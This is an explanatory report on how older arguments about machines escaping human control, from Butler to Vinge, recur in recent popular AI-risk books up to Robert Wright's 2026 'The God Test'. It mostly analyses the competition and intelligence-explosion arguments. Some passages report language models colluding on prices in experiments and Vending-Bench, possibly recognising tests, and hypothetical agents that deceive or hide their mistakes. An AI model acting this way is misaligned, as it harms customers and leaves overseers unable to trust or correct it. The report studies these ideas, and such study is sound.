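# How older arguments about machine danger recur in recent popular books on AI risk

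## The older texts, the recent books and what counts as a repeated argument

Popular books on AI risk explain the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers, above all the danger that machines more capable than people might escape human control. The genre took shape from 2013, and its authors include a filmmaker, a philosopher, a physicist and the co-founder of an AI company. Many of the books' arguments are much older. Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world". Other writers gave similar warnings in radio talks, journal articles and conference papers during the twentieth century.

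To check whether a book repeats an old argument, a reader needs a fixed list of texts and a rule for deciding when two arguments are the same.

### The older texts

Butler signed his letter "Cellarius", and The Press ran it in its issue of June 13, 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Alan Turing had already laid the foundations of computer science when he gave the next text, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), as a radio talk. He gave it on The '51 Society, a programme the BBC made in Manchester, where a panel discussed each guest's talk.

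Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), spoke to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959. The lecture became *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in the journal *Science*. The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes alongside Turing during the war, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) in the series *Advances in Computers*. He based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to a note of his quoted on the blog flyingpenguin (*Good 1964*).

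The last of the five is Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He prepared the paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored, and *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version the same year.

These five are a selection. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of when ideas about AI risk were first stated for LessWrong, an online forum where much of the recent debate took shape. The timeline runs from Butler to Vinge and has many more entries, including lectures by John von Neumann in 1948 and 1949 and a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Muehlhauser called it incomplete, and one reader suggested that a 1951 text by Good contained an earlier hint of one idea. Another reader complained that the list was cherry-picked because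 it left out the sceptics. When Muehlhauser asked for critics from before 1993, that reader named two people but cited no text.

Both complaints also apply to the shorter list. "First" can only mean first known. And because the texts were selected for their warnings, we can't tell from them how common such warnings were at the time, or how many other predictions about machines people made and forgot.

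### The recent books

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published the first of the recent books, *Our Final Invention*, in 2013. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, followed with *Superintelligence* (2014), the most academic book of the group. Burden and colleagues (2023) report in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human extinction, that Bostrom's book nevertheless drew wide press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

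Max Tegmark followed with *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell with *Human Compatible* (2019) and Mustafa Suleyman, writing with Michael Bhaskar, with *The Coming Wave* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The latest book in the group is Robert Wright's *The God Test*, which Simon & Schuster published on June 23, 2026. Wright was already covering AI in 1983, when he interviewed the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton for a magazine article on the subject.

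| Year | Author | First readers or listeners | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Butler, sheep farmer, later a novelist | Newspaper readers in Christchurch | People are creating their own successors and will end up as the machines' domestic animals |
| 1951 | Turing, mathematician | BBC radio listeners | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control |
| 1960 | Wiener, mathematician | Scientists of all fields | A fast, learning machine can do harm before anyone understands it, so its makers must be sure of the purpose they give it |
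| 1965 | Good, statistician | Computer specialists | Human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early, and on its being docile |
| 1993 | Vinge, mathematician and novelist | Symposium on future technology, then magazine readers | Superhuman intelligence will be possible within thirty years, and the human era will end soon after |
| 2013 | Barrat, filmmaker | General readers | Machines smarter than people may prove impossible to predict or control |
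| 2014 | Bostrom, philosopher | Academics, then a wide public | The first superintelligence could decide humanity's fate, so people must learn to control it before they build it |
| 2017 | Tegmark, physicist | General readers | Machines may come to outdo people at everything, and people should decide now what future they want |
| 2019 | Russell, computer scientist | General readers | Machines built to pursue fixed objectives grow more dangerous as they grow more able, so designers should leave them unsure of what people want |
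| 2023 | Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind | General readers, policymakers | AI and synthetic biology will spread fast and cheaply, and states must find a way to contain them |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | General readers | If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die |
| 2026 | Wright, journalist | General readers | AI is a turning point in the history of life on Earth, and humanity needs political and moral change to come through it well |

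The older texts are short, while the recent ones are whole books, with far more room for evidence and replies to objections. Butler and Turing both addressed the general public, so the older texts can't be classed as expert writing and the recent ones as popular.

### Four terms

The recent books share terms that the older texts lack, so a reader who looks only for those terms will miss the early versions of the arguments.

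In this report, *superintelligence* means a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Bostrom's definition is wider because it doesn't specify what kind of thing the superior intellect must be. Vinge also allowed for routes other than a thinking computer, such as large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. Good used the term "ultraintelligent machine", and Butler wrote of man's "successors".

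*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Burden and colleagues define it by values, calling a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Under either definition, an aligned system can still behave badly, because a system that faithfully serves a criminal is aligned with that criminal.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of the definition matters for the older texts. Butler expected machines to keep people fairly kindly, as people keep horses and dogs, rather than kill them. Muehlhauser lists Butler's letter under existential risk, which is defensible only if being kept in comfort by machines counts as a drastic loss.

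An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other aim. Money is an everyday example because people with quite different ambitions all find it useful. For a machine, the usual examples are staying switched on and gaining resources.

### The five parts of an argument

This reference divides an argument about machine danger into five parts, using its own scheme rather than one established in the literature. The *conclusion* is the outcome the author predicts or warns of. The *mechanism* is the main process the author expects to lead from capable machines to that outcome. The *premises* are the assumptions that must hold for the mechanism to work. The *evidence* is whatever the author offers in support, from an analogy to a laboratory result. The *remedy* is what the author wants done.

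A *recurrence* is the reappearance of an argument with the same conclusion and mechanism, even if its other three parts change. Two invented passages, one in the style of 1910 and one in the style of 2020, illustrate this.

> The adding machine has come into every counting-house, and the clerk who once added a column in his head can no longer do it. The same will happen to every art we hand over, because a skill that nobody practises dies. A people without skills must live within the limits of its engines. The schools should forbid these machines.

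> AI systems now draft, diagnose and plan, and soon they will check their own work. Workers who never practise a skill lose it, and drivers raised on satellite navigation already struggle to read a map. A society that has lost its skills cannot overrule the systems it depends on, so employers should have staff work without AI one day a month.

Both writers conclude that people will lose control of their machines because unused skills decay, so the second passage repeats the argument of the first. Both also assume that people will stop practising whatever a machine does for them. The later writer adds the premise that AI systems will take over the checking too, which would remove people's last chance to maintain their skills. This writer also uses drivers rather than clerks as evidence, and proposes a monthly exercise rather than a ban.

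If the second writer had said instead that people will lose control because AI systems hide their plans, the conclusion would still be old, but the argument would be new. An objection that refuted the first passage might not apply to the second. A shared conclusion is therefore not enough to count as a repeated argument. Burden and colleagues group Butler's letter with *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as expressions of one long-standing fear, that creations will turn against their makers. That grouping is fair as a remark about fear, but it is too coarse to tell one argument from another.

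A weakness of this scheme is that the result depends on how specifically the mechanism is described. Nearly every text in the table shares the mechanism "machines become powerful", but no two share one described in full detail. The working rule is to state the mechanism in a single "because" clause, specific enough that someone could accept the conclusion and still reject the clause. Some cases will remain debatable.

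### Transmission, independent reinvention and self-repetition

An argument can reappear for three reasons, each of which requires different evidence. A later author may have taken it from the earlier text (*transmission*) or reached it without that text (*independent reinvention*), or one author may have restated their own argument (*self-repetition*).

A citation, a quotation or a documented contact shows that a later writer got an argument from an earlier one. Vinge quotes Good's central passage and names him. Barrat quotes it too, and travelled to interview Good's friends in Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had spent his last decades. Bostrom also quotes the passage in his book.

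Such evidence does not always show that an argument was repeated. Wiener names Butler four times and writes that the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer", so he plainly knew of Butler's prediction. But he also remarks that the machines of Butler's day involved only power and no thinking, and he gives reasons of his own, chiefly that machines can act faster than people can understand them. Because Wiener reaches Butler's conclusion through a different mechanism, this is not a recurrence under the rule above. Personal contact is even weaker evidence. Barrat reports that Good and Turing talked about intelligent machines during the war, but that does not establish which arguments either man got from the other.

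Sometimes a recent book repeats only a phrase from an older text. In the opening chapter of *The God Test*, Wright explains that AI systems able to improve themselves could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in machine ability. The phrase comes from Good's 1965 paper, though Wright does not name him in that chapter. Such a distinctive phrase suggests that Wright got it from Good, probably through many intermediaries, but doesn't show that Wright read the paper.

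Independent reinvention is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires showing that the author did not get the argument from the earlier text, even indirectly. Missing citations are poor evidence, since popular authors often leave them out and ideas also spread through conversation and film. Better evidence would be a dated draft from before the author encountered the earlier text, or proof that the text was unavailable to the author, for example in an unpublished archive. An author's own testimony helps, but people forget where they got their ideas. A LessWrong contributor, in *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, was struck by how much Wiener's 1960 article overlapped with the forum's own discussions of AI risk. That overlap is real, but it could have come from influence or independent reinvention, so it should be classed as recurrence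 by an unknown route.

To establish self-repetition, it is enough to show that one person wrote both texts. This can take some work when a writer used a pseudonym, as Butler did. A later article in The Press, digitised by the newspaper archive Papers Past, identifies him as the letter's author and says that he developed its ideas in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Good is the clearest case of self-repetition. Muehlhauser quotes his 1959 prediction of an "explosion" once machines can design better machines, and Good (1962) wrote of "an explosive development in science" in a collection of speculative essays, three years before his famous 1965 paper. Counting these as three separate statements would make the idea look more widely held than it was.

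### When fiction counts

There are far more novels, plays and films about dangerous machines than arguments about them. A work of fiction counts as a source here when its author gives a reason for the danger as well as a plot. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) qualifies because it gives a reason that a philosopher could restate without the characters. Its machines smother human life because they carry out to the letter their directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm".

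Muehlhauser applied a stricter test and included fiction only if it introduced an important new idea. He left out *The Terminator* (1984), which a reader had suggested because it is what most people think of when AI risk comes up. This test suits a timeline of first statements, but it would be too strict for a study of repetition, because a later author may have learned an old argument from a popular story that repeated it.

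Leaving out fiction would also misdate some ideas, as two of the older authors implied. Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effect of the coming change, because their work required them to think through in detail what technology might do. Just after his passage on the intelligence explosion, Good called it curious that the point "is made so seldom outside of science fiction".

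## Competition that hands control to machines: from Samuel Butler to Robert Wright

Butler did not expect machines to turn against people. He expected people to hand over control themselves, and later writers explained why they might do so even if nobody wanted the result. In its full form, the argument has four steps:

1. Firms, armies and states compete, and those that leave more work and more decisions to machines tend to beat those that leave less.
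2. The losers copy the winners or go under, so reliance on machines grows.
3. People make more copies of the machines that do best and scrap the rest, so machines improve by selection, as livestock do under a breeder.
4. In the end, people depend on machines that they can no longer direct or do without.

The argument is that people will lose control to machines because anyone who holds back will fall behind competitors. Each manager or minister who hands over a decision may be acting sensibly, since a rival will gain by doing it first. No machine has to rebel or even want anything. Many texts that look like early versions of the argument contain only one or two of its steps.

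### Butler's three versions

Butler began by observing that machinery had developed far faster than any animal or plant, and he asked where the trend would end, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), their history of early ideas about evolving machines. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would still need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. But he also pointed out that machines already helped to make other machines, so this need might not last.

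Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, had already marvelled at machines that make machines in his 1844 novel *Coningsby*. Samuel Butler's 1863 letter added the idea of evolution. Butler concluded that machines would rule people, relying mainly on how fast machines were improving. He did not explain why people would go on improving them despite this danger, and so did not use competition to support his conclusion.

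In a second letter to The Press, *Lucubratio Ebria*, published on July 29, 1865, Butler reversed himself and described machines as extensions of the human body that make people stronger and cleverer and improve the surroundings in which each generation grows up. In both letters he assumes that machines improve quickly and that people rely on them, but in the second he does not treat machines as rivals. A plough, for example, in effect gives a farmer a longer arm, and the comparison works as long as the farmer decides where to plough. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer, took a similar view in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), where he imagined people gradually replacing parts of their own bodies with synthetic ones.

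Butler adds competition to the argument in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an invented country. Three of its chapters present *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise by an Erewhonian professor. According to the treatise, people put enormous labour and thought into "making machines breed better and better" because they believe it is in their interest. Machines cannot struggle against one another as animals do, so people do it for them, and anyone who neglects to improve his machinery falls behind his competitors. The treatise combines all four steps of the argument, and of Butler's three texts it is the closest to modern versions.

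*Erewhon* also answers the objection that a steam engine cannot give birth to another. Butler replied that reproduction can be a group effort. Clover needs bees to pollinate it, and only some ants in a colony breed, yet nobody denies that clover and ants reproduce. He argued that machines reproduce in the same way, with one set systematically producing another.

The fictional author in Butler's novel also argues that the human body may waste away, because natural selection will no longer favour strength if machines make the weak as capable as the strong. Butler was writing satire in a character's voice, so he may not have believed these arguments, but they were in print by 1872.

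Butler's contemporary Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of modern economics, stated the selection step more exactly than Butler did. Around 1867 he read a paper called *Ye Machine* to a small discussion club in Cambridge. It described a mechanical learner made of wheels and bands that might build others like itself. The descendants would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep running longest. Natural selection, he wrote, "involves only purely mechanical agencies", so it would apply to them in full. According to Taylor and Dorin, the paper was not published until 1994. Writers who stated the same conditions before then almost certainly did not draw on it.

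### Dependence without rivals, rivals with a revolt

Over the next eighty years, fiction writers took up separate parts of Butler's argument. George Eliot, whom Butler suspected of borrowing from him, wrote in 1879 of machines that would leave people unemployed and feeble. E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is entirely about the last step. His characters live underground in single rooms, and one Machine supplies everything they need. They exchange ideas all day and have become physically helpless. The Machine has a "mending apparatus" that repairs its faults, and their civilization ends when the mending apparatus itself breaks down and nobody can fix it.

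Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, but his story does not repeat the competition argument, because nobody in it adopts the Machine to keep up with a rival. Forster added the point that dependence is dangerous even if the machine is harmless and does its job, because people who can no longer live without a system are at risk from any fault in it.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, the motive is at first economic. A factory mass-produces artificial workers because they are cheaper and more productive than people, and robots soon do most of the work in the factory too. Then a scientist experiments with giving robots feelings such as pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and rise up. People lose because the robots hate them, so under the "because" rule this is a different argument from Butler's, though it begins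 similarly.

In *R.U.R.*, the robots cannot make more of themselves without a secret formula kept in the factory's safe, and this formula becomes the besieged humans' only bargaining chip. Of the early authors Taylor and Dorin survey, only Čapek engages significantly with the possibility that people might control how machines reproduce, an idea that matters for the later debate. Most of the others treat the evolution of machines as inevitable.

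In Philip K. Dick's story *Second Variety* (1953), the competition is military rather than commercial. The West is fighting a long war against the East and builds killer robots to gain the advantage. Each generation is more capable than the last and can repair and manufacture itself. Eventually the robots become too dangerous for their designers to go near, so the designers leave them to reproduce alone. Nobody stopped developing them earlier because both sides wanted to win.

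### Having very little choice

The same reasoning soon appeared as a forecast. Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1966 passage in which the British writer C. Maxwell Cade applied the argument to governments. A state that had paid for a machine of superhuman ability would want to use it for major decisions. Limiting what the machine could know would make its advice worse, but without limits its judgement would in effect govern the country.

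Cade thought that rivalry would push nations to hand control to machines. A nation with such a machine adviser would rise quickly, so the others would have to choose between "surrendering national control to mechanical ministers" and submitting to countries that had already done so. He expected this to end in a single authority ruling the Earth. The argument in *Erewhon* clearly recurs in Cade, who adds the dilemma over information, which explains why partial reliance on machines might be unstable. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published in the same year, tells a similar story about American and Soviet computers.

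Cade's dilemma is partly oversimplified, because ministers already take advice from officials who know more than they do, and they keep some control by asking for second opinions and dismissing bad advisers. The dilemma holds only if the machine's advice is both much better than any alternative and too complicated to check.

Hans Moravec, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence and argued for building them anyway. Machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition, he wrote, but "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". Besides competition between nations, he cited the deadly virus, asteroid or other disaster that will arrive sooner or later, which a larger, more capable culture has a better chance of surviving. A culture would therefore have a reason to build the machines even if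 a treaty ended the rivalry between nations. But this argument shows only that a culture needs to become more capable at some point, not that it must do so as fast as possible. Asteroids large enough to end a civilisation are rare, so a few decades' delay would add little risk from them.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached the opposite conclusion in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He had been reading Moravec, and he quoted at length a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the passage, taken from his manifesto, Kaczynski argued that people might drift into such dependence on machines that they would have to accept every decision the machines made. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought the argument deserved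 an answer. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

Joy also grouped the three technologies together because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying machine or organism can spread after a single mistake. His essay shows how an argument passed from one writer to another more fully than most popular writing on the subject, since a reader can follow the dependence argument from Kaczynski through Kurzweil to Joy.

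### Conditions and institutions

These writers used Darwin's theory mostly as an analogy. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, tried to turn it into an argument with testable premises. He pointed out that natural selection works wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants leave more copies than others, even if no genes are involved. AI systems meet all three conditions if developers make different models, build new models on old ones, and copy the designs that succeed.

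Hendrycks argued from this that selection could favour "selfish" AI systems. In his example, one company tells its AI agent "don't break the law", and a less responsible company tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that the first can't. Even if it rarely breaks the law, it will do somewhat better overall, and other companies will copy it. Meanwhile, supervisors who go months without finding an error will stop checking, because checking costs money. One careful developer can't prevent this, because a less careful one will build the agents that spread.

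Hendrycks counts behaviour as selfish if it helps a system's own information to spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. He says that an AI which takes over a job and leaves a person unemployed is often behaving selfishly. This definition makes his conclusion easier to establish but milder than it sounds, since it also covers adding machines that took over clerks' work. To conclude that AIs will deceive and seek power, he needs a further premise, that those traits will help systems to spread.

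*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, makes an argument about institutions that does not depend on machines being selfish. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if every system does exactly what its owner tells it. The paper adds that losing human influence in one area can weaken it in others. For instance, a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to lobby for laws that suit it.

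The older writers mostly pictured "man" on one side and "the machines" on the other, whereas Kulveit and colleagues explain which human ties would weaken and why. But the size of the pressure they describe is uncertain. Many states look after pensioners and disabled people who do little paid work, partly because those people have votes and relatives. No historical case settles whether votes would still protect people once nobody's labour mattered.

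### What Wright added

Wright's book places the competition argument within the history of life. Cells joined into organisms, organisms into societies, and societies into a worldwide network that Wright, following the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, compares to a global brain. The "God test" of the title is whether people can overcome their tribal habits and cooperate across borders in time to manage what is coming.

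Wright uses "evolution" in more than one sense. In one, he calls language models products of "a kind of natural selection", because their training repeats in months some of the work that evolution did on the human brain over millions of years. A reviewer on the blog Finite Ape rejects this comparison because a training algorithm works out which change to the model would reduce its errors and makes that change, whereas natural selection can only choose among variants that already exist. The reviewer is right about the difference, but the competition argument doesn't depend on how training works.

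It depends on the second sense, selection among finished models in the market. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Wright argued that buyers do not really want a perfectly honest AI. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate does not want it to admit that there are no other offers. A firm that tells an agent to raise revenue through social media will want it to recognise powerful people and win their favour. So even if AI systems had no inherent tendency towards deception or power-seeking, customers would pay for both. *Book review*, a post on *The God Test*, quotes Wright's examples of roles in which people expect an AI to be less than fully truthful, such as friend, therapist and legal representative.

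Wright's most distinctive addition is that ordinary consumers do much of the selecting, and that they select for character as well as performance. Butler's buyers wanted better machines in general, and Hendrycks stressed companies that cut corners. Wright is hopeful that people who choose AI systems that flatter them less would do themselves and others some good.

He can also cite evidence from existing AI systems, which none of the older authors could. In one experiment, two language models ran rival firms that made widgets. The models were told to maximise revenue and allowed to talk to each other, and they in effect fixed prices. The programme's host, Nathan Labenz, added that some models have also colluded on prices in Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI model runs a vending-machine business.

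Labenz also reported a caution from an employee of the AI company Anthropic, who told him that models may recognise Vending-Bench as a test and that its instructions resemble those that give a model permission to cheat during training. The employee thought that training models in long, competitive settings that often rewarded deception would probably cause a problem.

The results show that models can collude when they gain from it, but not that the market has selected for collusion. Showing that would require evidence that colluding models won more customers than honest ones, and that developers then built more models like them. Wright gives a plausible account of why a company might not notice collusion. The company sees only the result of an agent's long strategy and may not ask how the agent achieved it.

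Wright described further layers of competition above the market in a conversation with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). Laboratories race each other, firms want to be the first to adopt what the laboratories produce, and nations race too. He took another danger from a paper that Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and another co-author. If two nuclear powers both believe that the first to build superintelligence will dominate the other, the one slightly behind has a reason to attack before it is too late. Wright's version therefore allows for a catastrophe before anyone has won, whereas in Cade's the losers merely submit.

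Wright quotes Hendrycks in the book on how competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek affected OpenAI's release process, but that doesn't show that he took the selection argument from Hendrycks. Wright had already applied evolutionary thinking to human society in *The Moral Animal* and *Nonzero*, long before Hendrycks wrote about AI. At most, the evidence supports the view that an older argument recurs in Wright's book with some influence from Hendrycks.

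Critics have attacked the book's cosmic story more than its argument about competition. The New Republic calls the idea that evolution moves in a direction "nonsense", pointing out that bacteria, worms and algae are still thriving and that many complex creatures have died out. Wright replies that a tendency towards complexity does not imply a purpose. A reader can side with the critics and still accept the competition argument, which depends only on rivals and copying. The cosmic story affects how momentous the change seems and how hard Wright thinks it would be to stop.

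### How a small advantage takes over

Selection can be surprisingly quick. In an invented example, delivery firms use two types of scheduling system. The cautious type waits for a manager to approve each route, and the independent type does not. At the start, 1% of the systems are independent. Because they are a little faster, their number grows 1.2 times as fast as the number of cautious ones in each round of purchasing.

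The ratio of independent to cautious copies therefore rises by a factor of 1.2 per round. After *n* rounds it is 1.2ⁿ to 99, so the independent type has a majority once 1.2ⁿ is greater than 99, which happens when *n* is just over 25.

| Rounds | Share of independent systems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 25 | 49% |
| 26 | 54% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 40 | 94% |

If firms buy once a quarter, the independent type goes from rare to a majority in six and a half years. Its share stays at or below 6% for the first two and a half years, so anyone who warned about it then would seem to be worrying over nothing. No firm chooses the final result, since each only buys the faster system.

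The result depends on the advantage staying at 1.2. A regulator might remove the independent type's advantage by requiring a manager's approval for every route. If the rule came in at round 10, the type's share would freeze at 6%. Buyers or developers could also stop its growth by withdrawing one in six independent copies every round, which would lower the growth factor from 1.2 to exactly 1. If they withdrew one in five, the factor would fall to 0.96, and the type would slowly disappear.

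The advantage might also fade by itself. Delivery speed has a limit, and makers of the cautious type could speed up its approval step.

A rule that covers only part of the market is less reliable. Suppose it covers 90%. As long as the two parts stay separate, independent systems can take over the unregulated part but can never exceed about 11% of the total. If firms from the unregulated part can win customers in the regulated part, independent systems regain their advantage and the rule comes under pressure. This is why so many versions of the argument end with a call for international agreement.

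Firms could go back to the cautious type even after its rival had taken 94% of the market, if they still employed people who knew how to plan routes. To get from a large market share to a loss of control, the argument also needs Forster's premise that people who stop doing something lose the ability to do it.

### If people do the selecting

In the example, people decide which systems to buy. The main objection to the whole argument is that if people choose which machines get copied, the machines that spread should be useful and obedient. Bernal seems to have assumed this in 1929, when he wrote that people would not let artificial life evolve freely except in experiments.

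*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper that responds to Hendrycks, develops the objection by comparing AI with domestic animals. It draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The more foresight and planning guide a process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. Breeders can select for docility and against aggression, and AI developers can do something similar. The paper therefore argues that it isn't clear selfish traits would win, even in a ruthless market. A popular essay with nearly the same title, *the selfish machine*, adds that people are products of natural selection and so tend to project their own aggression onto machines, which have a different origin.

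Wright's point about customers is one reply. Breeders select for what suits them, which may not suit anyone else. A good guard dog obeys its owner but is dangerous to strangers, and an AI negotiator loyal to its user may deceive everyone it deals with. A second reply is that buyers can select only for what they can see. If a system hides its mistakes well, buyers will favour it over one that reports them.

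The domestication objection is strong against the claim that competition will produce selfish machines, but much weaker against the argument in *Erewhon*, which already includes human selection. Butler's professor says that people breed machines because they believe it serves their interests. He fears that people will succeed, and that machines too useful to give up will come to determine how people live. Perfect obedience would prevent neither this nor the weakening of institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

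The objection also holds only if people keep doing the selecting. Hendrycks expects firms to let AI systems develop the next generation of AI systems, at which point people would no longer be doing it. *The Selfish Machine* agrees that if systems competed and reproduced without human supervision, they would be a grave danger. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether people will hand over that task. Competition has already led them to hand over others, and the objection offers no reason to expect this one to be different.

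Finite Ape's reviewer takes a middle position. The reviewer thinks that tuning chatbots to please users resembles breeding, but that developers get too little feedback for this tuning to have changed the models much so far. Turning wolves into dogs took far longer than the few years developers have spent tuning chatbots.

### From destroying machines to slowing them

Butler proposed the most drastic remedy, which was to destroy every machine. "War to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", he wrote in 1863, though he thought people were probably too dependent on machines to do it. In *Erewhon*, the professor's treatise persuades the country to scrap most of its modern machinery. Erewhon can do this without losing out to competitors because it lies hidden behind mountains and has no industrial rivals.

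Joy's proposal of 2000 was narrower. He wanted to give up dangerous research but keep existing technology, and he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. Hendrycks suggested designing better motives into AI agents, limiting what they may do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. The target has become smaller with each version, from all machines to a few fields of research to the behaviour of particular systems. Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, still advocate a complete ban on superintelligence.

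Wright mainly asks for delay. He argues that jobs, schools, families and security will all need time to adjust, so when companies complain that a rule would slow them down, the right response is that this may be an advantage. He thinks a pause in training new models "might not be a bad thing". Progress would continue during a pause, since people would keep finding uses for existing models.

By June 2026 the idea had some support within the industry. In a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, Anthropic had acknowledged that a slowdown might become necessary. Wright welcomed this but complained to The Cognitive Revolution that the company was only proposing to begin studying what a pause would take. Speaking to *Fortune*, he asked more sharply why a company that had predicted this moment for years had no plan for it (Lichtenberg 2026, *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*).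 Anthropic declined to comment.

The competition argument makes any slowdown look difficult, because those who slow down fall behind. Labenz, putting the case for racing as strongly as he could, argued that making powerful AI safe may require the help of powerful AI, so a careful company should build a lead and then use it to get through the most dangerous stage. A lead of three to six months in 2028 or 2029 might be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a related argument that democracies must reach superintelligence before China does. Wright accepts that Amodei is sincere but, Lichtenberg reports, calls the idea of an existential race with China a "suicidal ideology", since each side's fear of losing makes the race more dangerous for both.

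Supporters of restraint often point to nuclear arms control, but Finite Ape's reviewer identifies a weakness in the comparison. Nuclear weapons are mainly useful for deterring or fighting an enemy, so two countries that give them up together may both be better off. AI makes money for the firms and states that use it, so they would lose money immediately by giving it up, even if everyone else did the same. The New Republic is more pessimistic, noting that eighty years under the nuclear threat have not made humanity wiser or more cooperative.

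Wright concedes that an agreement on AI would be harder to monitor than one on nuclear arms. He told Rozenshtein that inspections alone would not be enough. He also wants closer scientific and economic ties with China, because countries that work together learn more about what each is doing. A government that could see its rival slowing down would have less reason to fear doing the same.

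## Machines that design better machines: the intelligence explosion from 1949 to 2026

The competition argument needs rivals. But a single laboratory with no rivals could also lose control of its machines if they became good at designing better ones, because they might then improve faster than anyone could check or correct them. This is the argument from an intelligence explosion, and it has five premises:

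1. People can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. That machine can design a successor that is better still.
3. The same thing keeps happening, and improvements do not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.
4. Nothing outside the designs, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take, halts the process early.
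5. Machines that are good at designing machines are also good, or soon become good, at most other things, including getting their way with people.

If all five premises hold, machines quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people have to live with whatever aims the machines have by then. The older authors argued mainly for premises 1 and 2. Most of today's dispute is about premises 3 and 4.

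### From Campbell's story to Good's explosion

An early version of the sequence appears in *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a story in the pulp magazine *Amazing Stories*. Invaders from another star attack an Earth where intelligent machines do all the work. In one day, the machines put all of science into a new machine, F-1. F-1 builds a better machine, F-2, which takes F-1 apart because its own type is superior. F-2 then makes beings of pure force that far surpass it. A human scientist marvels that machines leap ahead overnight, while living things need thousands of years to advance a step. A recent retelling, Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*, treats this speed of change as the story's thesis.

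In the story, the invaders wipe out humanity while the machines fight to save it, so Campbell had the mechanism of the later argument but not its conclusion. He also gave people a role that later versions drop, since F-1 makes its breakthrough by following up a human scientist's hunch about hydrogen atoms. One successor does turn on its maker, however. F-2's first being of pure force declares F-2 inefficient and attacks it, and F-2 survives only because it has already built a power plant strong enough to destroy the being.

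A factory is normally more complicated than its products, yet living things reproduce themselves and grow more complex over time. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the mathematician John von Neumann was looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines could do this too. In December 1949, in the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois, he said that automata below a critical size can make only simpler automata. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his claim that above this size the process "can become explosive", with each automaton making others more complex than itself.

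Von Neumann was discussing complexity rather than intelligence, and the passage contains no warning. The bibliography of *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the lecture's text to von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death. Good can't have taken the idea from this book, which came out a year after his paper. He could have read a more guarded version in a 1948 lecture, printed in 1951, in which von Neumann said only that automata above a certain level might "construct higher entities".

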